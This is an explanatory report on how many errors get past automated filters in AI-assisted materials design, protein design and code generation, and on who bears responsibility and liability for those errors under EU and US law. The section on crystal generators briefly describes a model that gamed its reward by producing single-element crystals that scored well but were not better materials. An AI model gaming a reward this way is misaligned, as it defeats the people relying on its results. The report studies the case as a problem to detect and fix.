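A common pipeline for designing protein binders uses RFdiffusion to generate a protein backbone, ProteinMPNN to select its amino acids, and AlphaFold2 to predict whether the result would attach to the target as intended. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* describes using this pipeline to design binders for a protein found on multiple myeloma cells. The same study also used BindCraft, which improves each design using AlphaFold2's predictions. A high AlphaFold2 score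 is weaker evidence for a BindCraft design, because BindCraft has already optimised the design against that model.

*Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that before AI methods, typically fewer than 1% of designs bound their targets, and for some targets fewer than 0.01% did. Rates are now much higher but vary widely. *Extracellular Peptide-Ligand Dimerization Actuator Receptor Design* reports that 33% of its designs worked, and puts the rate for RFdiffusion at under 20%. Its own designs were for short peptide targets and were filtered by calculated binding energy rather than structure prediction, so the two rates can't be used to tell which filter is better. Success also varied within that study, and one of its three peptides had only one working design.

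Passing a structure-prediction filter has sometimes been a poor guide to laboratory results. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, the first round of designs had high AlphaFold2 confidence and predicted shapes close to the intended ones, but did poorly in the laboratory. These proteins only had to fold correctly, a simpler requirement than binding a target.

Some papers call passing the filter "success", which makes their figures easy to misread. *AlphaDesign* reports a success rate of 39.1% for its 50-amino-acid binders under one standard set of computed thresholds, and 6% for the same designs under stricter thresholds. Both rates measure the share of designs that are plausible in this report's sense, not the share that bind.

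A design can pass a binding test even when its predicted structure is wrong. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* includes an antibody fragment that attached to the intended part of a coronavirus protein, but at a different angle from the one predicted. AlphaFold 3, which came out after the design work, predicted the actual angle and would have rejected the design. The researchers attributed their success rate, which they called "quite low", to their filter's limited power.

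### Crystals predicted to be stable

The usual filter for crystals compares the energy of a proposed compound with the energy of every mixture of other listed compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. Software calculates the proposed compound's energy, normally with an approximate quantum method called density functional theory. If no mixture has a lower energy, the compound is on the *convex hull* and should be stable at absolute zero.

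The comparison includes only compounds already in the database. A missing competitor can make a proposed compound look more stable than it is, but never less, so gaps produce false claims of stability. The calculation also leaves out temperature, which can favour a different arrangement of atoms.

In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME used machine learning to add hundreds of thousands of crystals to the list of predicted stable compounds. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results and, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found little evidence that the candidates were novel, credible and useful all at once. A candidate that isn't credible or new is an error in a list of new stable crystals, but one that only lacks a known use is not. Because their finding combines these criteria and concerns missing evidence, it doesn't show what share of GNoME's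 predictions is wrong.

Generators can also exploit the hull calculation. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a model whose reward increased without limit the further its crystals fell below the hull. It learned to produce crystals of a single element, which scored well without being better materials. The researchers stopped this by penalising all such crystals. In one version, training then raised the share of crystals that passed a benchmark for stability, uniqueness and novelty from 13.4% to 39.3%. But the reward and the benchmark shared some components, so part of that gain may not appear in an independent check.

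### Making 34 of the predictions

Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 three-element compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and used X-ray diffraction to see what had formed. The pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged.

| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that a database had predicted as most stable | 6 |
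| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version, or another solid solution | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 |

Only 8 of the 34 (24%) formed an ordered compound with the predicted composition, and chemists had already reported three of those eight. Three met the strictest standard for novelty, which requires an ordered compound at a composition nobody had reported.

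The other 26 aren't all database errors. Arc melting is quick and cheap, but another method might have produced some of the missing compounds, and some might be stable only at temperatures too low for the atoms to rearrange. The results for three compounds were inconclusive. In two of them, the team could not tell whether the iron and cobalt atoms were in the predicted order, because the two elements scatter X-rays so similarly. The third was ambiguous for other reasons.

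The databases sometimes conflicted, though, which is evidence of error even without an experiment. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For each of these, at least one database must be wrong about whether the compound is stable, although many of the differences were small.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also found a better filter. Eleven of the compounds were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and had a structure calculated not to distort spontaneously. All eight successes were among these eleven. The researchers derived the filter from the same 34 compounds, so it still needs a test on new ones.

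In earlier tests, the success rate for compounds predicted to be stable varied widely with how researchers chose the targets, so no single rate describes such compounds in general. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported, by staying within one well-understood chemical family and picking compounds far below the hull. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

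### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The best-known claim to have confirmed such predictions came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were on or very near the hull in the Materials Project database, and the team had cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data. Robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray patterns, and machine-learning models inferred from each pattern which compounds were present. This automated analysis was a second filter after the hull calculation.

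Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Leeman's group judged that about two thirds were more likely known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that most of the rest had been reported before. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same sites at random, whereas each element has a fixed place in the structures predicted in the database. Leeman and colleagues regard the disordered version as a different material, so making it doesn't confirm the prediction. Other groups reached similar conclusions.

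The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in a 2026 paper, *Author Correction*, that they had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also checked the X-ray patterns by hand. After dropping one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, they confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and found the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed this work.

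The escape rate therefore depends on the claim. At most 4 of 40 accepted results (10%) were wrong if the claim is only that the sample contained the target, in either an ordered or a partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues' analysis found that all 41 were wrong if the claim is that the laboratory had made a material new to science. Reading the X-ray patterns more accurately would help with the first kind of error, but it would not make a known material new.

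The definition of success also explains much of the gap between the A-Lab's corrected rate of 63% (36 of 57) and the 24% that Di Gianluca and colleagues found. If they had counted disordered versions of the predicted structures, as the A-Lab did, about 16 of their 34 compounds (47%) would have been successes.

False claims of novelty are hard to avoid when the check is a database lookup. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds before they started but later found three of their compounds in old papers. The Materials Project had labelled one of these, YSnCu, "theoretical", although a standard catalogue of known crystals included it. Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 database targets and then reported that 6 of the 7 were already known. The generative model MatterGen proposed a compound whose disordered form chemists had first made in 1971.

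The A-Lab article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and its abstract gives the corrected count of 36 compounds from 57 targets. In the PubMed Central copy, the editorial summary below the abstract still has the earlier count of "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets".

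## Where the errors that escape are found and whom they reach

An escape rate is an average over easy and hard tasks, common and rare inputs, and both tested and overlooked properties. Escaped errors tend to cluster, so a pipeline with a low escape rate can still be unreliable for some tasks and users.

### Hard tasks and weak tests

With the CodeContests tests, GPT-4o's escape rate was 0.5% on the easiest contest problems and 42% on the hardest. Suppose a pipeline with those rates delivers 900 easy programs and 100 hard ones. Four or five of the easy programs and 42 of the hard ones would be wrong. The overall escape rate would be under 5%, but nine in ten of the wrong programs would come from the hardest tenth of the tasks. Someone who read 100 programs at random would come across about five wrong ones on average, while someone who read the 100 hard programs would come across 42.

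Yu, Cao and colleagues found that easy and hard tasks can both have weak tests, so difficulty isn't the only thing to look for. Before generating anything, a team can look for weak tests by adding deliberate mistakes to working code and seeing whether the tests catch them.

### Inputs that the tests leave out

Suppose a billing program works every day except 29 February. If a team tests it on 300 random dates, there is an 81% chance that none of them is a leap day. The program then works for up to four years, until every customer's copy fails on the same day. Its average failure rate of one day in 1,461 does not show that all the copies will fail at once.

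Tests written by language models leave out some inputs more than others. For *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), Shi, Luo and colleagues had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four ways of prompting. This produced 14,320 tests, of which about a fifth failed to run properly. The rest usually tried both values of a true-or-false input. They were much worse at covering unusual inputs:

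| Input that a function might receive | Share of applicable cases covered |
|---|---|
| True or false | over 93% |
| An empty value | 38.8% |
| A missing value (null) | 34.8% |
| A negative number | 23.8% |

The tests were also poor at checking error-handling code, scoring 0.10 out of 1 for exception handlers. Simpler functions had the same gaps, but they were smaller. Human testers also favour normal inputs, but when a model writes both the program and its tests, nobody may ever consider what happens if a value is missing.

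A fault that affects one input in a trillion will almost never appear in ordinary use or random tests, but an attacker needs to find that input only once.

### Code that works and is insecure

*BaxBench* (2025) measures how often working code is insecure. It asks models to build 28 web backends (the parts of web applications that run on a server) in each of 14 frameworks, for 392 tasks in all. Functional tests check that each program works, and then prewritten exploits attack it. One task is a calculator that should return 5 when a user enters 3 + 4 − 2. A program that runs the user's text as Python code will pass that test, but it also lets anyone send a command that the server will carry out. Across 11 models, the exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

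The true share was probably higher, because an exploit can reveal only the weakness it was written for. For *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), von Arx, Mündler and colleagues had GPT-5 write new exploits for the same 28 applications. The new exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as the original ones had, and when the researchers audited all 71 by hand, they judged only one unsound. The new exploits still missed 164 insecure programs that the original ones had caught, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

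In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used existing software instead. In their benchmark, SusVibes, agents have to add 186 features to open-source Python projects. Human programmers had once built each feature with a security hole and later fixed the hole. Hidden tests, based on those that came with the fix, check whether the agent's code has the same hole.

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django. The agent's version returned immediately if an account existed but had no usable password, but for a username that didn't exist, Django did the usual slow calculation. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames were real. No functional test would detect this, because the function returned the correct answer in both cases.

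Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI coding, runs an extended version of SusVibes. The company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* covers 21 combinations of agent and model up to May 2026, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) adds one from September. The last column below is an escape rate calculated from the published scores, with the security tests as the stricter check.

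| System and tasks | Passed functional tests | Insecure among those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, BaxBench with its original exploits | 81% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40 new applications by von Arx and colleagues | 83% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ten hardest of those | 83% | 70% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, SusVibes | 57% | 79% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, Endor Labs' version | 85% | 87% |
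| Cursor with GPT-5.5, Endor Labs' version | 85% | 72% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1, Endor Labs' version | 87% | 57% |

The SusVibes rates overstate the rates for ordinary code, because the researchers chose features that people had already got wrong. They are still useful for comparing systems. The two Cursor combinations passed the functional tests equally often, but the one with GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as many secure programs.

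Newer agents have a lower escape rate, but more of their code passes. In Endor Labs' runs, 86% of the passing programs from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 were insecure, compared with 57% from Claude Code with Fable 5.1. For every 100 tasks, however, the two agents produced about 48 and 50 insecure programs that passed. A team that shipped everything that passed would therefore get far more secure features from the newer agent, but no fewer insecure ones.

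Asking for secure code helps to varying degrees. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, 73% of its passing programs were still insecure, down from 79%. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a larger improvement on BaxBench. Exploits succeeded against 22 of 73 working programs in three setups with no security reminder, and against 9 of 67 when the model received detailed requirements from a security knowledge base. The setups all used the same 28 applications, so these totals count some applications more than once.

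A written requirement can still go unmet. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had models write programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. The instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, which attackers can use to smuggle in data. In one setting, all three of Kimi-2.6's programs passed every public test, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs put the fragments in order and joined them without checking for overlaps. The tests checked whether the programs assembled messages correctly, but not whether they refused bad ones.

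### Insecure code as a template

Code that passes the tests also becomes an example for whoever writes the next piece, including other agents. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety bug had once existed, meaning a bug that lets a program read or write outside its allotted memory. They removed the code at each place and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

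GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts compiled and withstood the known attack 91% of the time when code elsewhere was secure, but 42% of the time when it was insecure. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The researchers picked places with similar code nearby, and the agents had to use the surrounding project to do the task. In a second experiment, agents wrote web applications next to other applications they didn't need to consult, and the average gap was only 8 points.

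When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in about 70% of cases. A separate review step might therefore catch many of these errors, although the figure doesn't show how often the same agents would raise false alarms about secure code. When asked to explain the vulnerable code instead of reviewing it, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project.

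### Independent programs that failed together

A team that distrusts one program or filter can add another, but this helps only if the second fails on different cases. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to achieve this through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority result is used.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

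Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at UCLA, objected that a stricter development process and more testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently and had never claimed that voting was useless. The objection is a good reason not to apply their tenfold figure to other software, but it doesn't justify assuming independence, because even well-tested programs can share whatever faults remain.

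Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why programmers who never talk to each other can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the chance that independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that programs built by different methods can in principle do better than independent ones if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

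Language models also share hard cases. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, a model from another company, on 128 maths problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and both models failed at least 95% of the time on 38 of the problems. Using both models improved results by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if they had failed independently.

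Coding agents also fail on some of the same tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, 175 agents had all failed to solve the same 26 of the 500 tasks. Some of those tasks probably have faulty tests or misleading descriptions, so the overlap isn't entirely due to weaknesses in the agents.

### Two filters that miss the same errors

Suppose two filters each accept 1% of wrong candidates. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of that 1%, or 0.01% of wrong candidates, will pass both. If they accept exactly the same wrong candidates, 1% will pass both and the second filter adds nothing. The table shows the effect on 100,000 candidates, of which 1,000 are correct and pass both filters.

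| Filters' mistakes | Wrong candidates that pass both | Number | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 10 | 1% |
| Partly shared | 0.5% | 495 | 33% |
| Identical | 1% | 990 | 50% |

In the middle row, 2% of wrong candidates are deceptive. Each filter accepts half of the deceptive ones and rejects all the other wrong candidates, so its false positive rate is 1%. A quarter of the deceptive candidates pass both filters, which is 0.5% of all wrong candidates and 50 times the rate for independent filters. A third filter of this kind would only halve the share that passes.

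To find out which row applies, a team has to run both filters on the same set of wrong candidates and count how many pass both. The filters' individual error rates are not enough to determine this.

Iyengar did this with eight language models that judged answers to problems from MATH-500, a maths benchmark. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Iyengar then compared asking one randomly chosen judge with taking a majority vote over nine such calls.

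| Answers accepted on MATH-500 | One call | Majority of nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers | 50.7% | 53.4% |

The extra calls mostly repeated the first verdict, whereas nine independent calls would have accepted more than 99.9% of the correct answers. The extra calls also raised the acceptance rate by a factor of 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for correct ones, so an accepted answer became slightly less likely to be correct on 61% of the problems, although the average over all problems hardly changed.

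On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, nine calls did help, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raising that of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, the system's success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. The calls helped here because wrong science answers more often divided the judges, whereas most judges agreed on many of the wrong maths answers. A team can find out whether repeated calls would help by trying them on a sample of answers it has already marked.

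Tests can miss the same cases that the code they check mishandles. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues had models write both the programs and the tests in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026). They collected 73,785 faulty programs, discarded the 43,272 whose faults almost any test would reveal, and kept the hardest fault for each task, 6,066 in all.

Test sets chosen by three common measures of thoroughness triggered wrong results in 32% to 39% of these programs. But the tests reported an error for only about 1% to 2%, because their expected answers were often wrong too. The models wrote the tests with the faulty code in their input, and earlier research suggests that they tend to derive expected answers from the code instead of the description. When Hamidi and colleagues gave the models only the description, detection improved by around 6.6% on average.

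These faults were chosen for being the hardest, so the 1% to 2% doesn't apply to faulty programs in general. The tests often ran the faulty behaviour and still passed it, which matters more for choosing a second filter, because more tests of the same kind would pass it too. A second filter is more likely to help if it gets its expected answers from another source, such as an older working program, or if it works on a different principle, like the physical calculations that exposed artefacts among high-scoring molecules.

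### From the filter to the people affected

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. It is one of the best-documented failures of automated checks, although it involved no AI-generated output.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a set of detection rules with 21 fields. The program that applied the rules received only 20 values. An automated validator approved the update because it was also written for 21 values. Earlier tests and releases had not exposed the mismatch because they had a wildcard in the last field, so the program never read the missing value. The first rule that needed it made the program read past the end of its data.

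The fault in CrowdStrike's update lay in an input that nobody had tried, and the validator was built on the same mistaken assumption that caused the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but its customers' staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures, so much of the harm fell on passengers and patients who had no dealings with the company.

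AI-written code has exposed users more directly. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the database behind Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. The site worked, but the database had no rules to restrict access. The database exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which an outsider could have used to take over agents' accounts.

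A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the November 2026 outages at the US National Security Agency and several American banks to botched patches for software flaws, which AI models are now finding faster than before (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Cliff Steinhauer, a director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance, told Forlini that there were so many updates that staff didn't always have time to test each one fully. Forlini's article doesn't attribute the outages to AI-written code.

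An error in a proof or a database usually reaches other researchers first. If a materials database lists an unstable compound as stable, a laboratory may spend weeks trying to make it. In drug discovery, a molecule that doesn't bind to its target will usually fail in the laboratory, before any patient takes it. But a harmful effect that no laboratory test looks for can reach volunteers in a clinical trial. Mistaken definitions in a proof library and errors in training data can resurface in the work of people who never saw the original output.

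People also notice some errors much sooner than others. A crash produces complaints within minutes, but a stolen password or a slightly wrong bill may go unnoticed for years. A team that judges its pipeline by complaints will therefore undercount the errors that people are slow to notice. The maintainer who eventually has to fix such an error may know nothing about how the code was written.

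## Who is responsible for the errors that remain

Asking who is responsible for an error can mean asking who *caused* it, who is *to blame* for it, who has to *answer* for it by explaining their decisions and putting things right, or who has to *pay* for the damage. Someone who had no way of knowing better can cause an error without being to blame, and a company may have to pay although it did nothing wrong, as insurers do.

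Suppose a company sells online storage, and coding agents wrote the program that controls access to the files. The program passed all its tests, and no human read it. A customer shares a folder with a flatmate and later withdraws the permission. The program refuses new logins by the flatmate but still accepts a phone that logged in earlier, a case that none of the tests covered. The former flatmate uses the phone to copy the customer's tax returns and delete the family photos.

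The intruder is plainly to blame, but suing a former flatmate may not recover much. The table applies the four questions to everyone else.

| | Caused it? | To blame? | Has to answer? | Has to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, its model wrote the fault | Only if it hid or ignored a known weakness | For what it told the company about the model | Usually only if a contract requires it |
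| Storage company | Yes, it released the program | Probably | Yes, to the customer | Usually |
| Author of the tests | Yes, by leaving out the case | Depends on the time and information they had | To the company, for what the tests covered | Rarely, because employers normally pay |
| Person who signed off | Yes, by approving the release | Only if they could have found the fault or refused | To the company, for the approval | Rarely, for the same reason |
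| Customer | No | No | No | Bears any loss that nobody else covers |

The company is probably to blame because it should have tested what happens when customers withdraw access, which they do all the time. It would be harder to blame anyone for a fault like the timing leak in Django's password check, which no functional test would have detected. The model developer supplied the faulty code without knowing what the company would use it for or whether anyone would read it.

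### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that machines can leave nobody to blame comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). It has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
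3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has better information than the person watching, or operates where no expert is available.
5. People will not give up such machines, because simple programs that they could verify cannot do the same work.

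Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions. In one example, a lift learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, costing the company a good deal of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

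A program written by coding agents usually stays the same until somebody changes it, so the third step doesn't apply directly. But Matthias also discusses programs produced by simulated evolution, where machine-written code that programmers can't check for errors comes between them and their product. A generate-and-filter pipeline is much like that. How far the argument applies depends on what prevents people from confirming the output. The storage company could have read its access program or paid someone to, so it had more control than it used. If the program had been too long for any team to understand, Matthias's argument would be stronger.

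The fourth step has the same weakness. Matthias considers a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without a senior pathologist, and rejects having an expert confirm each diagnosis because nobody would need the machine if experts were available. But a software company that bans code review usually employs people who could do it.

### Choosing to deploy

The main reply to Matthias is that releasing a program without understanding it is a choice. The storage company couldn't predict everything its program would do, but it fully controlled the release. It knew that nobody had read the code, and it could have hired a reviewer, started with less sensitive files, or waited. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. But he calls that a different point and adds that there may have been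 no safe alternative to sell.

In another footnote, Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their best doesn't help in deciding who is responsible, because the figure doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. But people can be to blame for harm without being able to predict the particular instance, as when a haulage firm never checks its brakes and one of its lorries crashes. A company that releases 1,000 programs with an escape rate of 2% can't tell which 20 or so are wrong, but it knows roughly how many to expect. If it never tried to measure the rate, its ignorance is hardly an excuse.

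The reply doesn't show that somebody is to blame for every error. If the company tested carefully, found a low escape rate and had a good reason to release the program, the intrusion may be an accident. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society covers the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents.

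Somebody may still have to answer for an error and pay for it even when nobody is to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. The paper begins with two meanings of "responsible": that a person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that others may fairly feel resentment or gratitude towards them. A company that released unread code can always explain why it did so, even if it doesn't know why the program failed.

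### Reviewers who take the blame

The opposite danger is that people will blame someone who could have done little about the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's 2019 article discusses the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments and automation had contributed to them.

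A company can create a moral crumple zone by having an employee approve every change its agents make. An employee who must approve 240 changes in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. The developers whom Le and colleagues studied had about that long per patch, and they reached opposite verdicts on 18% of them. If one of the 240 changes lets an intruder in, the log will show that the employee approved it, and the company can say that a human reviewed the change, although its schedule made a proper review impossible.

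Whoever wrote the tests can be in the same position, because almost any error that gets past them looks in hindsight like a missing test. Before blaming either of these people, an investigator would have to establish whether they had the time and information to find the fault, and whether anyone would have listened if they had tried to stop the release.

### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they took every care, and it expressly counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), one of the directive's recitals says that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. The rules cover products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, but they exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a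 business.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A customer doesn't have to show that anyone should have read the code, because the test is the product's safety rather than how the company worked. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements and, when the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, of any failure to prevent it. An access-control program arguably has that purpose. The actions of a third party, such as the intruder, don't reduce the storage company's liability, but the customer's own fault might, for example if the customer had posted the password online.

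The directive covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work

The customer could therefore claim for the deleted photos, although compensation for the distress of losing them depends on national law. The directive doesn't cover the copied tax returns, because copying a file neither destroys nor corrupts it. The customer would have to claim for those under data-protection law, which the directive leaves in place. A business customer could not claim under the directive for either loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes a similar limit for AI agents that handle money. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent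 loses, and JPMorgan leaves those losses with its clients.

The storage company counts as the manufacturer because it had the program made and sells it under its own name. The developer of the coding model would share the liability if the model were a defective component of the product. The model probably isn't a component, because the program runs without it, whereas a chatbot built into the storage service would be one.

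Companies that write software only for themselves may still be liable as manufacturers. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its rules also cover products that a business puts into service without selling them. If an employer's AI agents wrote the program that controls its doors, and a door failed to open in a fire, the employer might be liable. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reassures small firms that using AI internally doesn't make them manufacturers. This seems right for an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but not necessarily for a company that uses AI to write its own software.

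### Proving a defect that nobody understands

Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be very hard with a program that even its manufacturer doesn't understand, so the directive shifts some of the burden. Once the injured person has a plausible case, the company has to disclose relevant evidence, and a court can require it to present that evidence in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

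When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a further presumption applies, and the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, but it may have little evidence to do so if nobody has read its code. Its test results would help only if they covered the situation in which the damage occurred. Under these rules, the company that released a program therefore bears much of the cost of not understanding it.

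The company can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Proving that nobody looked isn't enough. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the same defence in the earlier directive, held that the standard was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry practice. The defence would fail for the storage program because a careful programmer would have found the fault.

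The defence would probably also fail if an available AI reviewer could have found the defect, as reviewing agents often did in Sun and colleagues' study. It is more likely to succeed for a molecule that proves harmful only after years of use, if no earlier experiment could have revealed the harm.

The defence is harder for software makers to use because they usually keep the ability to update their products. It has to cover the whole period in which they had control, as well as the day of release. If a much better code reviewer that could find the defect appears a year after release, the company may lose the defence from then on. The company also can't excuse itself by arguing that the defect arose later if its own update, or its failure to supply a necessary one, caused the defect.

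### The state of national laws

The directive doesn't apply directly (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Each country has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were far behind in late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Countries |
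|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps taken | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and Austria has published a draft. But as of 4 December, Januschewsky could find no government bill before the Austrian parliament. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

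The national laws will also differ. According to Freeman and colleagues, Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and eight other countries have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions. A manufacturer might therefore have to pay for an undiscoverable defect in Finland but not in Germany. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden propose to make the presumption for complex products easier to trigger, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

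The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue on the basis of fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

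### Negligence and disclaimers in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. Other people harmed by software may have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

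Courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. Roughly, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Suppose reviewing the storage company's access program would have cost $5,000 and lowered the chance of a $2 million loss by one percentage point. The review would have prevented an expected loss of $20,000, so skipping it was negligent. But if no human could have understood the program, a review would have achieved little, and the court would have to consider whether a reasonable company would have released the program at all.

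Customers can also sue over a broken warranty. American commercial law normally implies a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, but sellers can exclude it with words such as "as is", and software licences usually do. Stanford Law School observes that companies now apply this language, written for software that people had built and reviewed, to software that nobody has looked at. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the new directive.

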